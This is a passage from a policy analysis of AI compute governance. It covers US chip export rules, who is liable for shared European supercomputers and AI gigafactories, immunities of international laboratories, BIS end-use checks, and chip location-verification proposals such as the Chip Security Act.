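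The affiliates rule covers far fewer parents, because the owner has to be on a US list, but it reaches further down the ownership chain. A company restricted because of its owners passes the restrictions on to any company it owns at least half of. If a listed company owns 50% of a second company, which owns 50% of a third, all three are restricted, although the listed company's economic share of the third is only 25%. If the listed company owns 49% of the second, which owns all of the third, neither the second nor the third is restricted by this test, although the listed company's economic share of each is 49%. A fixed percentage makes the rule predictable, but it also lets companies work out exactly how large a stake to sell to avoid the restrictions.

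The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade arrangement with China. But the suspension applied to every country, according to Thompson Hine. BIS expected the pause to spare exporters 245 license applications over the year. That number probably understates the rule's reach, since many exporters would drop a restricted customer without applying.

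The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had scheduled the affiliates rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the United States and China. Less than a week after the extension took effect, BIS tightened a different control on Chinese companies by announcing the remote access rule.

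Suspending the affiliates rule leaves a gap that the headquarters test does not close. Megaspeed has no Chinese parent on paper, so a new Japanese company that it half owned would not count as Chinese under that test. The new company also would not inherit Megaspeed's place on the Entity List during the suspension. An exporter should still treat Megaspeed's stake as a warning sign, and BIS could list the new company by name if it found it.

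### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, a data center project in Abu Dhabi, divides its roles among companies from several countries. The partners announced it in May 2025 as a one-gigawatt cluster within a planned five-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply the chips. SoftBank of Japan and the American networking company Cisco also joined.

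A Blackwell chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A full gigawatt could therefore power about 500,000 chips, or 20 billion TPP, which is some 25 times the allocation the AI Diffusion Rule gave the UAE. The first phase would hold around 100,000 chips. Even if G42 used all the chips from its November 2025 authorization there, they would make up only about a third of that number, and the rest would need other licenses.

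| Party | Role | What binds it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Supplies the chips | US license requirement for exports to the UAE |
| G42 | Builds the site and may own chips | UAE law; conditions on any chips licensed to it; US rules on later transfers and Chinese tenants |
| Oracle and OpenAI | Operate the cluster | UAE law on the site; US law as American companies; the same rules on transfers and tenants |
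| OpenAI and any other customers | Use the computing power | Their contracts, plus whatever limits on users the licenses contain |
| UAE government | Host state | Its commitments to the United States |

The partners' announcement did not state who would own the chips, though ownership affects almost every line of the table. If Oracle owns them, the US government can give orders to the owner directly, and G42 mainly provides the site. If G42 owns them, the US government relies on the license conditions and on its power to refuse the next shipment. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, Oracle as the owner would have had to fit the cluster within 7% of its worldwide computing power, while G42 would have needed national status.

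American ownership would not remove the need for a license in the Gulf states. Microsoft needed US licenses for the chips in its own UAE data centers because the Gulf requirement has no exemption like the one for the five newly listed countries. An American company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia if its supplier files a report, but it needs a license from BIS to equip one in Abu Dhabi.

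The UAE has also promised to align its security rules with those of the United States and to protect American technology from diversion. That promise binds the Emirati government, but it binds G42 only through Emirati law or the company's own license terms. BIS could punish G42 for breaking a license condition. If the Emirati government had ordered the breach, BIS could still blacklist G42, but the dispute would mainly be between the two states, over machines located in the UAE.

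## Who is answerable when several states or organizations share a machine or a model?

The partners in Stargate UAE have published little about who would answer if somebody misused the cluster. Europe's shared supercomputers are easier to examine because the laws and user terms that govern them are public.

### LUMI

The LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, contains nearly 12,000 AMD graphics chips. Each has a TPP of about 6,100, for a total of about 73 million, six times the threshold in the US remote access rule. A project using all of LUMI at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization would need about two months to reach the EU's reporting threshold.

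The LUMI supercomputer belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a body in Luxembourg through which the EU and European states buy supercomputers together. CSC, Finland's national computing center, runs the machine and represents the countries that helped to pay for it. EuroHPC JU signed the hosting agreement for this arrangement in November 2019 (insideHPC's *EuroHPC sets stage for pre-exascale LUMI supercomputer at CSC in Finland*, 2019). The consortium now has eleven member countries, most recently the Netherlands (IT4Innovations' *The Netherlands joins the LUMI consortium*). Norway, Iceland and Switzerland are members but are not in the EU.

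The law in force at the signing was the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2018/1488* (2018). It gave EuroHPC JU ownership of machines in LUMI's class but required it to entrust their operation to a host. The hosting agreement had to specify who was liable for that operation, under EU law supplemented by Finnish law, with the EU's Court of Justice hearing disputes. The regulation itself already established that EuroHPC JU is not liable for how the host operates the machine.

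LUMI's funders divide its computing time according to their contributions. The total budget is more than €202 million, half from the EU and half from the consortium countries (LUMI, 2023). The EU's half of the time goes to projects that pass a peer review. Each country distributes its own share under its own policies, as an extension of its national machines (Lappalainen, in *LUMI for Business*). Twelve authorities can therefore give projects time on LUMI, and they need not apply the same standards to AI research.

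None of the twelve checks every user. LUMI's terms of use (2026) make each project's principal investigator, usually a senior researcher, responsible for having new members' identities vetted. CSC can reject an application or suspend an account without notice. It may also access users' data and software to keep the service secure, but users remain responsible for obeying the law, including export restrictions.

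Suppose a Polish university receives time from Poland's share, and the principal investigator adds a colleague who fine-tunes a model to break into hospital networks. Poland approved the project but never considered the colleague. The investigator confirmed the colleague's identity, but that check did not cover his plans. CSC can recover its own costs from the colleague, but its terms disclaim liability for any loss. EuroHPC JU owns the chips and is exempt from liability by law.

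A hospital harmed by the attack never accepted CSC's terms, so the disclaimer would not bind it. It could sue CSC, but would probably have to show that CSC had been careless, which would be difficult if CSC had followed its own procedures. The colleague is clearly answerable, but he probably could not pay the damages. His university might also be liable, depending on whether he was acting as part of his job.

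The host must send EuroHPC JU an audit report and data on computing time every January. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft for a different machine led by Greece, gives a detailed example of such a duty. It would require the host to store usage data in a traceable form and allow EuroHPC JU to audit it. Investigators could use such records to learn how many hours each project used, but not what it trained.

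The access rules also classify users differently from American rules. The EU's share of LUMI is open to users established in an EU country or in one associated with the EU's research program. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Poland could meet that condition and still count as Chinese under the US headquarters test. It would need about 16% of LUMI's capacity to exceed the American threshold, a large share for one project on the current machine.

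That share will shrink with LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI. On August 31, 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) announced a contract for the new machine with the French manufacturer Bull. CSC will host it too, this time for six countries. The contract is worth €387.8 million, and LUMI-AI should offer ten times LUMI's AI capacity when it opens to users in 2027 (UT HPC's *Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI* (2026)). The whole machine could then reach the EU's reporting threshold in about a week. Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) reports that Norway is contributing €20.4 million and will get more computing power than its largest national supercomputer provides. That payment is about 5% of the contract price. If it bought 5% of the machine, Norway's share could reach the threshold in roughly four months.

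The division of roles will stay much the same. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024) approved a model hosting agreement for AI supercomputers owned by EuroHPC JU and operated by hosts. New hosts may depart from the agreement only with the Governing Board's permission.

### The AI gigafactories

The EU's planned AI gigafactories add private companies to this arrangement as the main investors. The European Commission has described facilities with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Under the same assumptions as before, if those chips ran as fast as H100s, one facility could do enough computation to pass the EU's reporting threshold in three days.

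Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), a consortium of companies and other organizations establishes each gigafactory. Its coordinator, which signs the hosting agreement, must be headquartered in the EU and controlled by EU owners, a stricter requirement than the American headquarters test.

| Role | LUMI | AI gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | EuroHPC JU | Shared: EuroHPC JU owns the part of the computing equipment that EU money pays for, unless the EU buys computing time instead |
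| Operator | CSC | A host that the consortium chooses |
| Funding | Half EU, half consortium countries | EU up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment; states at least as much as the EU; consortium the rest, plus running costs |
| Computing time | In proportion to funding | EU and states in proportion to funding; the rest for the consortium |
| Admission of users | EuroHPC JU and each country for their own shares | EuroHPC JU's board sets the terms for the EU's share; the consortium finds its own customers |
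| Liability for operation | Hosting agreement, with EuroHPC JU exempt | Hosting agreement, "where appropriate" |

If the EU pays 17% and the states match it exactly, the consortium controls 66% of the computing time. The host's annual report has to cover only the EU's share, so the one reporting duty that the regulation spells out does not apply to the largest part of the machine, where a company would most likely train a large commercial model. The hosting agreement must also give the EU "effective and proportionate" scrutiny of the gigafactory, and the negotiators could use that clause to ask for records on all users.

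Public funders can veto some decisions. Representatives of the Commission and the paying states form a governance body for each gigafactory. The consortium needs this body's approval for access agreements with foreign entities that might raise security concerns, for major changes of ownership or control, and for significant changes to the gigafactory's strategic purpose. It does not need approval for a large training run by a European customer.

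Responsibility is more divided when a gigafactory has sites in several countries. Each country's host answers to the EU only for the EU money it received. The consortium's members divide other liabilities among themselves in a private agreement, which an injured outsider may never see.

All this was still a plan in late 2026. The tender documents, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), are dated July 28. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* (2026), the EU intends to support up to seven gigafactories with as much as €10 billion of EU and national money, and hopes investors will add at least €20 billion. No consortium appears to have signed a hosting agreement by early December, so the parties can still decide who is liable for what.

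### Who is the provider of a shared model?

Under the AI Act, a model's provider answers for it, and the rules for the machines used to train the model do not determine who that is. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add that the consortium might be the provider instead, and that each case needs its own assessment.

OpenEuroLLM is an obvious test case. Twenty European universities, companies and computing centers have been working since February 2025 on open language models for all the EU's official languages. The project's budget is €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from an EU program. Charles University in Prague coordinates it. The other members include CSC, which operates LUMI, and AMD Silo AI, which belongs to the maker of LUMI's chips.

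Charles University is therefore the likely provider of models that the consortium releases together. It could argue that OpenEuroLLM is the provider, since the Act allows a provider to be a person, an agency or any "other body". But a research consortium of this kind typically has no assets apart from its members', and a regulator needs somebody it can contact and, if necessary, fine. A member that released a heavily modified version under its own name and on its own behalf could also become a provider.

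The duties would be light at first. Suppose OpenEuroLLM trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The Commission's approximation gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough for the model to count as general-purpose but not enough for it to be presumed to pose systemic risk. If the consortium released the model without charge under a free and open-source license, Charles University would not have to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A research-only license would not qualify for this exemption.

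The relief does not apply above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, where the provider must protect the model and, where appropriate, the physical infrastructure behind it. Charles University, the coordinator, does not run the data center in Kajaani. CSC offers LUMI at the user's own risk and does not promise that connections to it are secure. The university could therefore be answerable to the Commission for security that only CSC can provide, unless it negotiates better terms than an ordinary user gets.

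A member that supplies only computing power generally has no obligations to the Commission for the model. CSC would still have to give EuroHPC JU its usage data. It would also have duties under data protection law if the training data included personal information, and under US export law because its chips contain American technology. A government that paid for the computing time and received a copy of the model would be in a similar position, unless it had commissioned the model and released it under its own name.

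### Military and scientific projects

States that share a model may avoid these duties altogether, because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems on the market or in use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers a company working for an army as well as the army.

The Act's exclusion mentions only "AI systems", meaning finished applications, not the general-purpose models inside them. Defense ministries that trained a large model together therefore could not assume that the exclusion covered it. The question might never arise in practice, because ministries that share a model only among themselves are not supplying it commercially. If their contractor sold the same model to banks, the Act would apply to that sale.

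A second exclusion covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model's release. A laboratory owned by ten European states could therefore train a model well above the threshold and use it for physics or drug research for years without becoming a provider. Publishing the model for general use would probably end the exclusion.

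Both exclusions are sensible for small projects. Requiring a university to file papers for a model that predicts protein shapes would help nobody, and states rarely let the EU inspect their weapons. But neither exclusion has an upper limit on computing power, so both apply equally to a model larger than any on the market.

Europe's shared machines have become more open to defense work. The 2018 regulation gave them "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The 2021 regulation that replaced it no longer made the civilian focus exclusive, and it let the EU request direct access for cases essential to its security and defense. The January 2026 amendment dropped the civilian phrase from the general rule on use. It is less clear whether the 2018 wording still binds machines that EuroHPC JU acquired under that regulation, such as LUMI.

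### CERN's immunities

Legal immunity can also put a laboratory that states create by treaty out of reach. CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the border between Switzerland and France, has 25 member states and its own legal personality. Under a 2004 protocol, public officials need the Director-General's consent to enter its premises, though they may presume consent in an emergency such as a fire. Courts cannot hear claims over its official activities unless its council waives the immunity or one of a few exceptions applies, such as the one for traffic accidents.

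Such immunities exist because the host state could otherwise use its police and courts to control an organization that belongs to all the members. An AI laboratory would need the same protection. But the host's AI regulator would then need the laboratory's permission to enter, and the Commission might be unable to enforce a fine against it.

Victims can still have a remedy when an organization has immunity. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity partly because the claimants had other reasonable ways to pursue their case. CERN must provide a way to settle claims for damage it causes. Members can also agree on exceptions for particular dangers. A 2010 agreement between France, Switzerland and CERN gives the two countries' authorities a role in checking radiation safety. ITER, the international fusion project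 in France, has immunities, but its founding treaty requires it to follow French law on nuclear safety.

EuroHPC JU has milder protection, because the EU's privileges and immunities cover it. Nobody may seize EU property without permission from the Court of Justice. CSC has no such privilege, so the Finnish police could enter the data center with an ordinary warrant, but they would presumably need the Court's permission to seize LUMI.

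### When do member states answer?

If the organization itself is immune or has no money, the people it harms will seek redress from its member states. The main statement of the rules is the *Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations*, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2011. They are not a treaty, and governments dispute parts of them. Their starting point is that an organization answers for its own wrongful acts, and that a state is not responsible just because it is a member.

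The exceptions cover a state that knowingly helps the organization commit the act, directs and controls it, or coerces it. Voting in the usual way under the organization's rules does not by itself count as help or control. A state is also responsible if it uses the organization to get around its own obligations, for example by having a joint laboratory carry out a cyberattack that the state itself may not launch. It is responsible too if it has accepted responsibility toward the victim or led the victim to rely on its responsibility.

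The collapse of the International Tin Council shows how much outsiders can lose when the starting point is that an organization alone answers for its debts. In 1985 the council, whose members were tin-producing and tin-consuming states, ran out of money while owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the members in London. The House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the debts belonged to the council alone, and the creditors later settled for a fraction of what they had claimed.

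States that cooperate without creating an organization are more exposed to legal claims. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom once administered the Pacific island of Nauru together, and phosphate mining ruined much of its land. Nauru sued Australia alone. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let the case go ahead without the other two, and Australia agreed to pay compensation the following year. Three governments that ran an AI cluster by simple agreement would thus find it harder to avoid responsibility than three that founded a laboratory to run it.

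All these rules apply only when a state or organization has breached international law. No treaty forbids a state from training a dangerous model, and a model may leak and help criminals without anyone having committed a breach. International responsibility is therefore a weak substitute for a liability rule in the laboratory's founding treaty.

### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, compared the gigafactories to a CERN for AI in February 2025. They don't have CERN's legal status or public ownership, and most of their computing time would go to companies. Researchers who use the phrase "CERN for AI" usually mean something more ambitious, but they disagree about what it should be.

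The German nonprofit LAION took the comparison with CERN's open science most seriously. Its petition of March 2023 called for a publicly funded facility with 100,000 chips that would release its models openly. Researchers would operate the facility, and the participating countries' elected institutions would oversee it. Open release appeals to scientists in countries without a large AI company, but it also makes later use nearly impossible to oversee, because nobody can recall a published model.

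*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that member states jointly support one highly secure laboratory, the only place in the world permitted to develop the most advanced AI, and ban such work everywhere else. Signatories would share the benefits. It would be obvious whom to blame for a dangerous frontier model, since only one institution could lawfully make it. But the plan works only if every country capable of building such a model joins or obeys the ban, and no other institution could correct the laboratory's mistakes.

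*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, proposes a more modest version, an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' advanced models to study safety. The companies would keep their models and, presumably, responsibility for them. The paper acknowledges that companies may refuse such access for security reasons, and that the project could draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most needed.

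In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations proposed a design for such an institution. It estimated the cost at €30 to €35 billion over three years, mostly for computing power. That is similar to the cost of the whole gigafactory program, but it would fund a single institution with a public mission. The EU would build it with close partners from outside the bloc, and sensitive work would have tighter security than at CERN.

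*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than CERN. Intelsat, founded in 1964, ran the first global network of communications satellites, and its members' votes depended on their investment. The United States began with 61% of the votes, but from 1973 no member could cast more than 40%. The advantage of a similar structure for AI is that the United States might join, since it would not have to give up control at the start, but smaller members would have to accept paying for a project they could not stop.

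These designs cover votes and money in far more detail than compensation. They offer the hospital in the earlier example little guidance on whom to sue.

### Does pooling make oversight easier?

Supporters of pooling have a good argument that, for hardware, one large machine is easier to monitor than fifty small ones, and that each partner has a reason to check that the others are not misusing it. LUMI partly supports this, since it is publicly owned, its host records computing time, and EuroHPC JU receives an audited account every year. No government gets anything comparable from Aolani or Datasection.

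The main argument against pooling is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. On LUMI, the owner, the host, the country that allocates time and the project leader each have a clear task, but all four could do their tasks correctly and somebody could still train a harmful model.

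Pooling seems to make it easier to find out what happened but harder to hold anyone liable for it. The second problem results from contracts and statutes in which each participant limits its own liability, rather than from sharing itself, and participants could write different ones.

Space law offers a model in the Liability Convention of 1972. States that launch an object together are jointly and severally liable for the damage it causes, so a victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. If an international organization made the launch, the victim state must first claim from the organization. If the organization has not paid the agreed compensation within six months, the victim state can turn to the members that are parties to the convention. An AI laboratory's founding treaty could copy these rules almost word for word. Some governments might then decline to join, since a country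 with 2% of the computing time would risk paying for all of the damage. To address this, the treaty could let that country recover the rest from its partners. The EU would not need a treaty for the gigafactories, because it could ask for joint and several liability in the hosting agreements it has yet to sign.

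## Who can check what happens in a data center in another country?

Holding someone liable for misusing a shared machine requires evidence of what ran on it, which is hard to collect abroad. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. In the hypothetical example, American, Chinese and European officials therefore need Malaysia's consent to enter the data center and, in practice, the operator's cooperation.

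Outsiders can use trade to get that cooperation. BIS can require access for inspectors as a condition of an export license, and an exporter can require it in a sales contract. As with the remote access rule, this puts less pressure on an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

### American inspectors abroad

BIS calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* distinguishes two types. Pre-license checks test whether a buyer is genuine before BIS decides on an application, and post-shipment verifications confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them lawfully. Under the regulation for these visits, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *BIS activities conducted outside the United States*, officials are to follow the host country's laws "to the extent possible".

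The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how a check works. A specialist uses export records, license files and intelligence reports to pick a suspicious shipment. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer visits the site, collects evidence and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, for example because the company refused access or could not be found.

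BIS can put a company with an unverified rating on its public Unverified List, which makes later purchases harder. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if the host government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS starts moving the company onto the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts moving the company onto the Entity List. A government that blocks checks can therefore cut its own companies off from supplies.

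The audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus, but BIS uses the same process for chips. Officers carried out 676 of these checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One specialist looked at shipments from the past 12 months and another went back five years, and none had assessed which risks mattered most in their region. BIS opened 290 cases in the same period and had closed seven, since a case normally takes four or five years. A tenant can finish a large training run in three months, long before a typical case closes.

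BIS also has few people to send. Its undated program page lists eleven officers in nine cities. Of the five countries that BIS named as diversion risks in November 2026, only Singapore has a post on that list, and that office also covers Malaysia and Australia. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the total has since grown to 25 and that BIS's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise it to more than 65. Dozens of countries had no officer in 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS*, 2025).

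Advance notice gives a dishonest company time to prepare. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, who allegedly filled a site with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The replicas carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and, where possible, verifying a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically.

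Even a perfect inspection mostly verifies hardware. An officer who finds all 4,000 H100s in their racks still doesn't know who is renting them. To find out, the officer needs contracts and billing records, and the renters may change the day after the visit.

### Access to a provider's records

US authorities can get those records more easily if the provider is American. Microsoft refused to give US prosecutors emails that it stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed with the company in 2016. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it stores that data.

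The Act builds on an older statute that covers companies offering the public "computer storage or processing services", a description that seems to fit chip rental. Investigators can get a customer's name, address, payment details and connection times with a subpoena. They generally need a court order for more detailed logs and, in practice, a warrant for the contents of files. If an American company ran the Malaysian data center, prosecutors could therefore find out who had paid for the chips without asking Malaysia. But the provider's records would name only its direct customer, which in the invented case is the reseller.

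The CLOUD Act is also a tool for investigations, so BIS cannot use it to routinely monitor who is renting computing power. It does not require providers to keep records they would not otherwise keep, and it probably does not apply to a Malaysian operator with no American business.

To get records from such an operator, US prosecutors need a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state collects evidence for another. Under the treaty between the United States and Malaysia, in force since 2009, American officials send a request, and Malaysian authorities can then compel the operator to produce its records. Such treaties commonly let a state refuse if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law, and renting chips to a Chinese company is not a crime in Malaysia. Lying to a supplier or to customs usually is a crime, so investigators have a reason to look for fraud.

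Mutual legal assistance is slow. A US presidential review group found in 2013 that requests sent to the United States took about ten months on average, and requests from the United States to other countries may be no faster. The United Kingdom and Australia each have an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act that lets investigators on either side send orders directly to the other's providers in serious criminal cases. By contrast, China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign authorities data stored in China without official approval, so foreign investigators can't get most of a Chinese parent company's own files unless China agrees.

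### What host states check for themselves

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia began requiring anyone who exports, transships or transits high-performance AI chips of US origin to get a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule gives Malaysia a way to stop smuggling through its ports, which had embarrassed the country in Washington. But it covers only chips that leave or pass through Malaysia, so chips that a Chinese tenant uses in a Johor data center don't need a permit.

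In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the case rests on the alleged deception. If a company openly rented chips to a Chinese customer, there would be no such deception and Singapore would have nothing comparable to prosecute.

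These governments review proposed data centers mainly for their use of power and water. Singapore paused new projects in 2019 because of their electricity use and later approved some selectively, with energy efficiency as a main criterion. The Malaysian state of Johor set up a committee in 2024 that rejected nearly 30% of applications in its first months, mainly to protect water and power supplies. These reviews could also be a natural place to ask about tenants, because operators already have to submit forms and cannot build without approval.

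Indonesia has a more direct power under a 2020 ministerial regulation, which requires private operators of electronic systems, including cloud companies, to register and to give authorities access to systems or data for supervision and criminal investigations. The regulation serves domestic purposes, including control of online content. Indonesia could perhaps use it to find out who rents a cluster, but other governments cannot invoke it.

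Japan relies mainly on subsidies. It designated cloud programs as critical to economic security in December 2022 and has since subsidized domestic companies that install AI chips. A ministry can attach conditions to a subsidy, but a company that raises its own capital does not have to accept them.

Gulf states offer assurances about their data centers to attract customers and chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Emirati company G42 is developing a system to show members of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, how its customers use computing power. Saudi Arabia went further in April 2025 with a draft law on "data embassies", which would let some data centers on Saudi soil operate under a foreign state's law. The foreign state could then have legal authority over the data, but only Saudi police could physically enter the building.

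All these governments have some reason to stop smuggling, because it endangers their own supply of chips. They have much less reason to turn away lawful Chinese tenants, who pay rent and buy electricity. The United States needs their help most with these tenants, but their interests differ from its own on this issue.

### How to locate a chip

Some of this checking could happen without a visit. A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and authorized location, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. A separate test would have to confirm that each chip is actually at its authorized location.

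Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests as one such test. BIS would pick serial numbers from the registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If a tenth of a company's chips had disappeared, 30 random requests would include at least one missing chip with a probability of 96%:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96.

Data centers already swap out broken chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs. Newer racks would make requests for chips more disruptive, because several liquid-cooled chips share a tray. A Malaysian company also seems unlikely to give a foreign embassy parts of a working cluster unless its license requires it.

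Delay-based location verification needs no shipping. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond, and have to go both ways, which gives:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

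A chip that responds to a landmark in Johor within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away, so it cannot be in China. A few links, such as microwave, carry signals at close to the full speed of light, which would extend the limit to 1,500 km and still exclude China. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip must be within the distance limit for each one.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested the geometry on rented chips. Using 168 usable measurement points, they placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They placed an older V100, which had no measurement point as close, within 270 km of its claimed site. In another test, with 30 usable points, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and Reykjavik fitted the measurements as well as the claimed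 site in Sofia did.

Even 44 km is too coarse for some borders. Data centers in Johor (Malaysia), Singapore and Batam (Indonesia) can be less than 44 km apart, so this test could not reliably show which of the three countries a chip was in. For US export controls, knowing which of them it is in matters less than knowing whether it is in China.

The operator can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its answers. A slow answer therefore doesn't show where the chip is, and an inspector must treat a chip that never answers quickly as unaccounted for. Making a chip look closer than it is requires a stolen key or a relay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies key theft as the main security problem, because a computer near the landmark could use the stolen key to sign in place of a chip that had been moved to China.

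Alpay and Alpay's method identifies a chip without a secret key, using tiny differences in how fast the chip's parts reach memory. They argue that this "fingerprint" also defeats relays. That claim seems too strong, because they measured the network delay separately from the fingerprint, and a full scan of a B200 took about 2.5 seconds. A decoy computer in the right city could answer the quick network test and pass the slower fingerprint scan to a chip on another continent. The distance limit applies to the chip only if the chip itself signs the timed reply.

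Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the method would cost less than $1 million for the software on the chip and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on the same 2024 study by Brass and Aarne but gives a cost of less than $1 million over several years, with a few dozen landmarks. Even the higher estimate is small beside the $2.5 billion cost of Aolani's planned cluster. According to the paper, the software version is feasible in the near term, but hardware that strongly resists tampering still needs research.

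Researchers have built a basic version of location verification for the H100 chip, and Nvidia has developed its own. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes optional software that estimates a chip's location from its communication delay with Nvidia's servers. Smugglers would not install it voluntarily, which is the main argument for requiring location verification by law.

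### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In June its sponsor, Huizenga (2026), offered a version for the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. That version would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip had been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern".

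A mechanism need not involve the chip itself. Periodic site audits would count, as would location checks through a landmark or attestations from a US-headquartered company that kept control of the chips. The Secretary could choose different methods for different regions. The text does not direct the Secretary to require a remote "kill switch" or changes to the hardware. It also lets the Secretary keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness.

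Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that "periodic" audits would give companies time to move evidence and that the record of chips should be compulsory. Rehman has no legal training, but both points are sensible. The Act's wording allows surprise audits, so Commerce could fix the first problem in its regulations. Making the record compulsory is more important, because an auditor who doesn't know which chips should be in a building can't tell which are missing.

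The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia's engineers seem to have been less worried. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not confirm his account. For location checks, the delay tests and Nvidia's own software make his account easy to believe.

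The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need ten more employees to carry out the act, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. That would pay for writing rules and processing reports, but for few in-person audits of data centers.

By July the Act was due to go into the Senate's defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. Negotiations were still under way in mid-November and a final text was expected in December, so the Act was not yet law in early December.

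The Act would do little about rental. Under the June text, the Secretary would study ways to detect chips that have been illegally "accessed" or diverted, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. If a Malaysian operator rented every chip in its building to ByteDance without a license, each chip would still correctly report that it was in Malaysia. Foster plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would need a license to operate, and the license would be verified before the chip could connect. Such a license could in principle depend on the tenant, but someone would still have to identify the tenant.

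### Who is using the chip, and for what?

Other technical checks come closer to the user. The table compares what they can establish.

| Check | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have a chip, and where | That the entry is true | Simple to build, but BIS has no complete registry |
| Signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | Who is using it | Tested; Nvidia has optional software |
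| Provider's usage logs | How much computing each account received | Who is behind the account, or that the log is complete | Providers already keep billing data |
| Signed workload records | That a record came from a particular system and nobody changed it later | That the record covers all the work | Partly available |
| Network taps and power meters | Whether declared work fits the data traffic and electricity use | The customer's identity or intentions | Mostly research |

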